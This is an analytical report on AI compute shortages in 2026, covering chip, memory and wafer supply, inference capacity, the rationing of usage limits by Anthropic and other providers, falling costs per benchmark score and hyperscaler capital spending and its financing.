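The average TPU became about 21 percent more powerful, rising from 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for 72 percent of the growth and better chips for 28 percent. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping an eighth-generation TPU, which probably explains some of the improvement.

That was an exceptional quarter, since sales of all AI chips have recently grown by only about 26 percent a quarter. Even so, Google's shipment projections may be too high. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Google projects 4.3 million TPU shipments in 2026 and 10 million in 2027. Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters combined. If it shipped no more in the first quarter than in the second, Google would need about 2.5 million in the fourth to reach its 2026 projection, three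 times as many as Broadcom shipped in the third. Google's other design partner, MediaTek, could supply some of them, but probably not most.

### From packaging to memory

Wafers, memory and packaging have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, but the scarcest of the three has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks this change by estimating how much of each the four big American chip designers used.

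In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. TSMC responded by expanding quickly. According to estimates that Epoch AI collected, it could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, an almost fivefold increase in two years. The four designers' share fell to between 80 and 85 percent.

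Memory then became the scarcest component. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in early 2025, and by the second half of the year they were using nearly all of it. Memory became scarce less quickly than the jump suggests, because the jump came partly from new US export controls that had just shut out Chinese buyers, who had taken a large share in 2024. But demand was also rising fast. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the older H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

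Patel attributes the shortage to memory makers, which lost money in 2023, when prices were low, and stopped building new fabs. Meanwhile, developers released models that reason at length, which need more memory to keep track of the longer text. Memory prices took about a year to rise in response, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building.

Advanced wafers are likely to be the next limit. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 12 percent of them in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Patel thinks this option has run out, since Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer. Epoch AI's figure also counts only AI chips, not the processors and network chips used with them. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 61,000 logic wafers of all kinds. He expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts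 in 2026. If all of it used Rubin, it would need 1.2 million wafers, equal to more than a third of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. The designers can still take wafers from other products, but they could use up most of that supply within a few years.

### The memory shortage of 2026

By March 2026 the price of ordinary DRAM had roughly tripled, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, according to Patel, who expected it to double again. SK Hynix's results suggest that prices stayed very high. Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, a margin of 80 percent, which is higher than TSMC's. Samsung, which also makes many other products, forecast an operating profit more than 780 percent higher than a year earlier, according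 to The Straits Times.

Memory prices affect the price of AI chips far more than electricity prices do. Memory made up 63 percent of chip designers' spending on components at the end of 2025, up from 52 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that share, memory would account for about $6,300 of the $10,000 Nvidia pays suppliers for a chip it sells for $40,000. If Nvidia passed on the whole increase, doubling the price of memory would raise the chip's price by 16 percent, while doubling the price of electricity would raise it by less than 1 percent.

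Paying more can move memory from phones to AI, but HBM holds only a quarter to a third as much data as ordinary DRAM for the same area of wafer. The 288 gigabytes in one B300 therefore use as much wafer area as the memory in 72 to 96 iPhones with 12 gigabytes each. Patel forecasts that smartphone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027, mostly because cheap phones will become too expensive to make. Cheap phones contain less memory than others, so the share of phone memory freed would be smaller than the share of sales lost.

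Designers can also accept slower memory. Nvidia cut the memory speed it required for its Rubin chips by 13 percent so that more of the suppliers' output would qualify, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). This allows more chips to ship, but each one is slower at tasks that depend on moving data.

Forecasters disagree about when the shortage will end:

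- New fabs will start to make a real difference in late 2027 or 2028, according to Patel.
- The bank UBS expects DRAM to remain short until at least the second quarter of 2028, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026).
- SK Hynix said in October that the shortage could last through 2030.

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told reporters in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. The company benefits when customers expect a shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts. But customers have backed the forecast with money. Long-term agreements cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

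SK Hynix also says that customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as it can ship, but this evidence is weaker. Buyers in a shortage often ask several suppliers for the same goods, or ask for more than they need because they expect to get only part of it. Some of those requests could therefore disappear as soon as supply improves.

Estimates of the gap also depend on the kind of memory. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts who expect supply to meet about 60 percent of demand for HBM by the end of 2027. It also reports that manufacturers would have to raise output by 12 percent a year to close the gap, but that the research firm Counterpoint expects increases of only 7.5 percent. Over two years, that difference would leave output just 8 percent short of demand. The two estimates are consistent only if the second covers all memory, which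 would mean that HBM is much scarcer than memory in general.

The plans to expand memory production are large but slow. SK Hynix will spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. South Korea plans to double its memory production capacity within five years, or about 15 percent growth a year. AI chip sales are growing at ten times that rate. Memory makers can keep up for a while by making HBM instead of ordinary DRAM, and chips can use each gigabyte more efficiently, but neither method can make up such a large difference indefinitely. The shortage could plausibly ease in 2028 if demand slows, but it is more likely to last until 2030 if AI keeps growing at its present rate.

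### The case that chips will be the limit by 2030

Patel argues that memory and logic chips, not power, will limit AI by 2030. Companies can build a data center in less than a year and generate electricity in many ways, but a chip factory takes two to three years to build and needs machines with very complicated supply chains. He expects a shortage of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, to limit production in 2026 and 2027. By 2028 or 2029, he expects the limit to be the supply of ASML's EUV machines, which both logic and memory makers use.

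He supports this with a calculation for one gigawatt of Rubin systems, which needs about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine can expose about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so

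passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. That would give the industry about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if it made nothing else.

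This limit still allows a lot of growth. Patel puts current additions at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. Growing from 25 to 200 gigawatts in four years means growing 1.7-fold a year. With the usual 1.4-fold yearly gain in compute per watt, the computing power sold could grow

1.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2.4

times a year, almost as fast as now. If only half of the machines' capacity went to AI, it could still double every year. EUV machines would therefore frustrate the most ambitious plans, but they would not bring growth to a halt before 2030.

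The estimate of ASML's output already looks too low. If ASML's planned 30 percent increases apply to EUV machines, it could make about 90 in 2027 and nearly 120 in 2028. If output stayed at that level, chipmakers would have almost 800 machines by the end of 2030, and the ceiling would rise to about 225 gigawatts a year. The ceiling rises only a little because machines last for many years and most of those in use in 2030 will be ones ASML had already planned to build. Patel also left out improvements to the machines, which ASML sells as upgrades for existing ones.

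Power shortages were less severe than many people expected because companies found substitutes, and chipmakers might do the same. Patel's interviewer suggested making AI chips in older 7-nanometer fabs. Patel replied that old chips are much further behind than their raw speed suggests, because newer systems also move data between chips faster. On some tasks, Nvidia's Blackwell is about 20 times faster than its older Hopper chips. But TSMC makes both with the same generation of technology, so this gain came from better design, and engineers could use some of the same design improvements in chips made in older fabs. Patel accepts that companies might turn to those fabs if they become desperate.

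Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM looks harder. One HBM stack in a Rubin chip can move about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge could move at most 0.13. Much of the chip's computing power would go unused while it waited for data. Building DRAM in three dimensions is more promising and would store far more data for each EUV pass, but manufacturers don't expect to do this until the end of the decade or later.

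The weakest part of Patel's argument is the assumption that Nvidia plans for slightly fewer chips than developers ask for, and that each supplier further down the chain is more cautious still. That was a good description in March, but by October ASML was looking for ways to expand beyond its plans and TSMC had added another fab. These decisions will have little effect before 2028, but they could matter a great deal by 2030.

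### The case that chips outrun the buildings

The opposing view is that manufacturers already make more chips than data centers can use. Investors seem to share some of this concern. When SK Hynix announced its record profit, its shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall partly to fears that delays in building data centers would slow spending on AI. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a power shortfall in 2028 also supports this view.

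Builders also have to add more capacity each year to keep up with chip sales. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient, each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much power as the last year's. Builders who added 20 gigawatts one year would have to add 36 the next and 64 the year after. Patel himself said in March that Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all had data center delays, and that some were delivering less capacity than promised.

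Google has apparently run into both limits. In the March interview, Patel said Google was filling data centers with Nvidia's chips because it could not get enough TPUs. In July, its parent company's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said Google had begun delivering TPU systems to customers' data centers and would rent more capacity from other companies while it built its own, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026). This suggests that a shortage of its own data center space had become the more urgent problem, though Google also has commercial reasons to sell TPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* estimates that more than 20 percent of TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic.

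Prices can indicate which shortage is worse worldwide. If most new chips were going into storage, their buyers would have little reason to pay record prices for more memory. SK Hynix's 80 percent margin is therefore good evidence that chips were the tighter constraint overall in the third quarter of 2026. It is weaker evidence for 2027 and 2028, because customers signed contracts for those years before they knew how many of their buildings would be ready.

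### How both shortages can exist at once

The two views partly concern different periods. Fabs are harder to expand than data centers over several years, which supports Patel. Within a few months, however, chip deliveries can jump while the number of finished data centers is already fixed. Broadcom doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments in one quarter, but even a fast builder needs eight months or more to build a data center.

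Shortages can also differ between companies in the same quarter. Suppose one company has buildings ready for 1 gigawatt of chips but has received only 0.6 gigawatts' worth, while another has 0.9 gigawatts' worth of chips and room for 0.5. Together they have 1.5 gigawatts of chips and 1.5 gigawatts of space, yet they can run only

min(0.6, 1.0) + min(0.9, 0.5) = 1.1 gigawatts

The first company would correctly report a shortage of chips, and the second a shortage of buildings. If the second company rented the first one's empty space, they could run all 1.5 gigawatts without another chip or power plant.

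## How do shortages affect the use of models already trained?

A company short of computing power can ease the shortage within weeks by renting another company's data center. In May 2026 Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, so it rented all of Colossus 1, xAI's original data center in Tennessee. The deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits*, and Anthropic immediately raised its customers' usage limits.

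A shortage of compute can limit how much people use AI even while the best models keep improving. It can also delay later models if a developer moves chips from research to serving customers.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model first reads the prompt, processing all the tokens in parallel. The chips fetch the model's parameters from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens, so calculation takes most of the time. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the parameters again, along with stored results from the earlier text, but they do little calculation, so memory speed limits how fast the model writes.

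Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example in which one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one full read takes

500 GB / 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 reads, which take 868 milliseconds in total. If the rack served one person at a time, its processors would be idle for nearly all of that time. But each read can produce the next token for many people, so providers group requests into batches.

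Suppose a batch contains B requests, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. Calculation takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request over both stages. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds for the whole batch, plus 0.5 milliseconds per request for the stored results. The rack can calculate for one batch while it fetches data for another, so the slower process sets the pace:

time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

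| Requests in the batch | Time per batch | Rack's output, tokens per second | Each user's output, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Processing 100 requests together instead of 1 raises the rack's output almost a hundredfold, and each user waits only 6 percent longer. Beyond 869 requests, the rack's calculation speed limits its output, so a larger batch makes every user wait longer without producing more.

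Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs and found that chips reached about 65 percent of their rated calculating speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. It also allowed for a common shortcut in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Its final estimate was about 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

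### From one rack to the world

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200 chips for about 27,000 racks. Together they could write

400,000 × 27,000 ≈ 11 billion tokens per second

Another 21,000 racks of the newer GB300 bring the total to about 20 billion. The total falls to 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, which are typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Making the prompt 16 times longer cuts output 40-fold, largely because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the calculation grows faster than the prompt.

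The estimate covers only two types of chip, which had roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it assumes that all of those chips serve users and none train models. The world could also produce fewer tokens from a larger model. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that it is significantly larger, though some of the difference in price is profit.

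### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI expects global inference capacity for a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, in line with the total computing power of the world's chips. Total memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so computing power will be the tighter limit in the long run.

Demand appears to be growing much faster. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold a year, and so has the research group Exponential View's estimate for all providers. If both supply and demand kept growing at these rates, even a tenfold surplus of capacity would disappear in about two years:

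ln 10 / ln(10 / 3.4) ≈ 2.1 years

Current demand is harder to estimate. One approach is to count the tokens providers already process, and another is to start from the heaviest users, software engineers. There are about 30 million of them, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. Meta's employees used about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

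| Measure of demand | Tokens per second | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all platforms | 1.2 billion, probably including prompts | Many are probably short search summaries |
| All providers | 5 billion, including prompts | No breakdown by size of model |
| Engineers who use AI daily, at Meta's rate | 200 million, output only | Few companies use AI as heavily as Meta |
| The same engineers, at Apple's limit | 4 billion, output only | Treats a maximum as normal use |

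Only the last figure clearly exceeds the world's capacity, and only with the longest prompts. All four measures also mix large and small models, and price changes affected usage.

Another problem with treating the tenfold growth as evidence of a shortage is that Google had to produce the tokens it counted, so its supply must have grown tenfold too. Smaller models, better software and a larger share of chips devoted to inference could all have contributed. Epoch AI accepts that efficiency has arguably made the growth possible. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that demand for large models at today's prices is probably growing faster than new hardware alone can meet.

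### Capacity to run agents

Agents are especially exposed to the memory shortage because the record of what they have done grows with each step of a task. Providers can store the results of processing that record instead of repeating the work, which saves calculation but takes up memory. Long conversations fill a chip's high-bandwidth memory, according to SemiAnalysis, and providers then have to move some of the stored data to slower memory or disks.

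The May estimate did not capture this because it treated each request as a single exchange. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies a newer index to all the AI chips sold up to mid-2025 and up to mid-2026. By that index, agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index assumes that a model has 262,000 tokens of context already stored and processes about 1,000 new ones.

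Most of the gap between the two growth rates came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell chips provided about half of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 but 73 percent of the world's capacity to run agents, according to a Russian summary of the research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). For agents, one GB300 can do as much as eight of the older H200s.

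The index measures the theoretical output of chips. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300s produced about half of their theoretical output. If every type of chip falls short by the same proportion, the index's growth rate is still right. But older chips may come closer to their theoretical output because engineers have had longer to tune software for them.

Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Nvidia's Rubin chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, compared with the eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300. Extrapolating the 4.6-fold growth will therefore probably overestimate agent capacity in 2027, although a forecast based only on computing power would have badly underestimated it in 2026.

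### How companies rationed compute in 2026

Companies ran short of compute even though the world total looks ample. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, and those developers use much of their share for research. They also need enough to serve users at the busiest hours of the day.

In late March, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Anthropic had told subscribers that they would use up their allowances faster at peak times (8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*). Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. Frequent outages drove some business customers to competitors.

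Some changes affected the quality of answers. Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much its model thinks, and it made Claude Sonnet, a smaller model, the default. A shortage could plausibly explain both changes, but the company might have wanted to save money anyway, since many questions don't need the largest model or a long chain of reasoning. Tests of the best model at full effort therefore overstated the quality of the answers a typical user was getting.

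Other companies rationed too. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free up compute, and set daily limits for some subscribers. Google restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand in November 2025, and GitHub began charging for its coding assistant, Copilot, by usage. OpenAI was still better supplied than Anthropic. When Anthropic capped peak-time use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

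Lennart Heim, who studies compute, told Scientific American that a subscriber who uses AI ten times as heavily as another costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. A provider can respond by raising the fee or limiting use, and Heim thought companies preferred limits so that more people could keep using their models. Prices therefore don't reflect the full extent of a shortage, because it also leads to refused requests and slower service.

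The Colossus 1 deal is the best evidence that compute was limiting use. After it, Anthropic doubled its five-hour limits for Claude Code, its coding tool, and ended the peak-time reductions for its Pro and Max subscribers. It also raised the limits for developers who connect their own software to its Opus models. For the lowest tier, the limit rose from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute for input and from 8,000 to 80,000 for output, according to Shrivastava, in *Anthropic hikes Claude usage limits for paid users post SpaceX compute deal*.

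The relief was only partial. Anthropic also raised its weekly limits by 50 percent in May as a temporary measure and extended the offer four times. With the fourth extension, on August 18, it warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks, according to Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*. It then announced that from September 14 the limits would be permanently 25 percent above the old standard. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported this as an increase, while the blogger Reece (2026) called it bad news. Both had a point, since customers lost a sixth of what they had been getting:

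1.25 / 1.50 ≈ 0.83

### Customers or the next model

Anthropic runs training, research and customers' requests on one shared pool of compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which covers the company's October filing, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with up to 44 percent a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent, and free access took up to 7 percent. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", but the share it spent on research grew while it was limiting customers' use, so the shortage customers experienced was partly Anthropic's choice.

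Serving customers takes a small share of compute, so a modest addition can make a large difference to them. If each chip at Colossus 1 matched an H100, the site added 18 percent to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. By a rough calculation, using all of that added compute for paying customers would have expanded the capacity serving them by about two-thirds.

Anthropic could also have moved compute from research to paying customers. Moving a tenth of its total would have raised the compute for customers by 37 percent and cut the compute for research by 15 percent. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and at that rate research would have regained its old level of compute in about six weeks. The delay to research could be longer if the move interrupted an important training run. Scheduling reduces the conflict, since customers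 mostly send requests during the day and training can run at any hour. A source told Axios that Anthropic plans its training around peak times.

AI agents that help with research use the same inference capacity as customers, so a shortage can slow research directly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month.

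Serving customers also pays for later training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers. It can use that money to rent more chips, so a developer that turns away too many customers may have less compute for its next model. But getting more compute takes time, because developers have to book much of their capacity years before they know how much customers will use (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*).

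Rationing did not visibly slow the improvement of Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The gain of more than 11 points in five months was about twice the recent rate for the frontier. Epoch AI changed its scoring method in November, but this moved the scores of recent models by only about a point on average. Anthropic might have improved its models faster with more compute, but the shortage clearly affected its customers first.

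### The falling cost of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47 percent a quarter. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, counting both the number of tokens it used and the price per token. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

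The price of achieving a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, at 66 percent a quarter, and the rate slows to 32 percent two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, some of the early drop would come from lower profit, not from a reduction in the compute each answer needs.

A commenter on the article raised the opposite concern, that companies might be using investors' money to sell AI below cost. This is less convincing for Anthropic in 2026, because it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. In September it also cut the cost per task by about 40 percent from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and said it did this through lower prices and better efficiency, without reducing its margins.

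In its account of the research, though, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to ordinary work and that real users don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. Another commenter expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes failed attempts and the people who check the results.

Multiplying the 13-fold fall in price by the 3.4-fold growth in capacity would count the effect of cheaper and faster chips twice. The fall in price still greatly weakens the effect of a shortage on people who need only a fixed level of ability. A company that used ten times as much AI as a year earlier, at the same standard, would pay about a quarter less if it always chose the cheapest suitable model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an estimate that the world could soon run up to nearly 2 billion AI agents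 if they all used cheap models.

Companies that want the newest model for long coding tasks benefit much less from falling prices, because they keep switching to better models before the prices of those models fall. Their long prompts also use the most capacity. Epoch AI expects these companies to pay more in a shortage, and everyday users to switch to smaller models that soon match today's best.

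## How much depends on the companies and investors who pay?

Companies can change the pace of AI by spending more, controlling compute that others need, and choosing which models to build and release. They also lobby governments, mostly over rules such as export controls. Spending is the best documented of these because public companies report it every quarter.

### Forecasting capital expenditure

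Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centers. Companies define it differently, and only some count leased equipment. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gets a consistent figure by adding up cash purchases and new finance leases in the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. By this measure, their combined capex has grown 70 percent a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. If the trend continues, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026.

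Analysts expected much less. In *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, Chalfin and Pugh (2025) forecast that hyperscalers' capital spending would reach $602 billion in 2026, 36 percent more than in 2025. Both forecasts imply a 2025 total of about $450 billion, so they differ in the growth they expect, not in which spending they count.

The trend has done better so far. In February, Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That was an easy test because the companies had probably placed most of their orders by February. The third quarter was harder to predict. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and planned to spend another $232 billion by the end of December, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That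 would bring their total for 2026 to about $740 billion, excluding Oracle.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the year's total at $777 billion. If that is right, the simple trend's forecast was about 1 percent too low and the analysts' forecast was 23 percent too low.

### Does spending predict compute or just measure it?

Hyperscalers buy chips shortly before they switch them on. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon's managers, the company typically buys servers a few months before a data center opens. By the time a company reports its capital spending for a quarter, many of the chips are already running, so the reported figure measures compute already in use more than it predicts new compute.

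Plans and contracts give more warning and can help predict compute a year or so in advance, if suppliers deliver. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 capex forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

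Turning dollars into compute requires another assumption. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so 70 percent more spending should buy

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

times as much compute. In 2025, however, companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). AI may have taken a larger share of capex that year, or chips may have improved faster than usual. CreditSights estimated that about 75 percent of hyperscalers' capex in 2026 would go to AI, Silicon Canals reported.

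In 2026 the error could go the other way, because memory became much more expensive. If spending rises 70 percent and each unit of compute costs the same as a year earlier, new compute grows only 1.7-fold. The five-company total also omits some large builders, such as SpaceX, which owns xAI and plans to raise its capex from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Their rent helps pay for chips that the hyperscalers have already counted as capex, so adding rent to capex would count the same chips twice. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, tripling each year.

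Developers' spending is also an imperfect guide to how much compute they have. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, yet an internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic ended the year with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, 74 percent of OpenAI's 1.9. Timing probably explains some of the difference, since a developer that expands late in the year pays for only a few months of the new capacity. Prices also differ. When demand exceeded its capacity in 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

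Vanguard's figures show hyperscaler spending leveling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Compute would keep growing, but more slowly. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold in 2027, so that chips added that year make up 60 percent of it by the end of the year. If spending then stayed flat and each dollar bought 30 percent more compute every year, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in 2028, 1.6-fold in 2029 and 1.5-fold in 2030. However, analysts badly underestimated spending in 2026, so their forecast is weak evidence of a coming plateau.

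### Who controls the compute?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But companies that own scarce compute have so far been willing to rent it to rivals that can pay. Google and Amazon rent chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with theirs, and Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The owners' control has a clearer effect on the price of compute than on who can build a frontier model.

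OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how quickly companies install their chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. About 16 million would have been running if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six. Epoch AI's September estimates for the three developers add up to 3.5 million H100 equivalents, or 22 to 30 percent of those running. Adding Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38 to 51 percent.

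The leading developers can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking compute from other uses, such as recommending posts or running smaller companies' models. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world total tripled. If a group of developers starts with a share s of the world's compute and keeps growing faster than the total, it will use everything after

years = ln(1 / s) / ln(developers' growth / world growth)

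The table shows this for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a share of roughly 20 percent, and for all five developers, which had about 40 percent. It uses both the threefold growth of 2025 and the 2.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026.

| Developers | Starting share | Their yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years until they use everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 3× | 5.6 |
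| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 2.6× | 3.7 |
| All five | 40% | 4× | 3× | 3.2 |
| All five | 40% | 4× | 2.6× | 2.1 |

These are upper limits, because other users will always want some compute. The rows for all five developers are more speculative, because there is little evidence of how fast Google DeepMind's and Meta's compute is growing. Still, the calculation suggests that fourfold growth cannot continue far beyond 2030 unless the whole industry speeds up.

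Once the leaders run out of other companies' compute to take over, the growth of their own compute will depend on how many chips the world makes. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, capital spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 / 1.3). It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $9.5 trillion in 2029, or about 9 percent of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, compute would grow more slowly, although developers could still train better models with better chips and methods.

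### When hyperscalers run out of their own cash

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for new data centers with money from their existing businesses. But their cash spending on property and equipment has been growing 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing 23 percent. Epoch AI projected in June that this spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

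As projected, the four largest companies together spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent a combined $45.2 billion more than they took in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. The projection was less accurate for individual companies. Alphabet was projected to start spending more than it took in in early 2027, and Meta in the third quarter of that year, but both did so in the third quarter of 2026.

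If both trends continued, the companies' own cash would cover 72 percent (1.23 / 1.70) of their spending a year after the crossing and 52 percent after two years. They would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to pay for the rest. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports an analyst's forecast that the four companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, a third of it beyond the cash their businesses generate. That total looks low compared with Vanguard's figures, which would probably mean a larger gap.

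All five hyperscalers remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data center over several years. But as the companies' spare cash runs out, the pace of construction depends more on outside investors.

### How investors paid for Anthropic's compute

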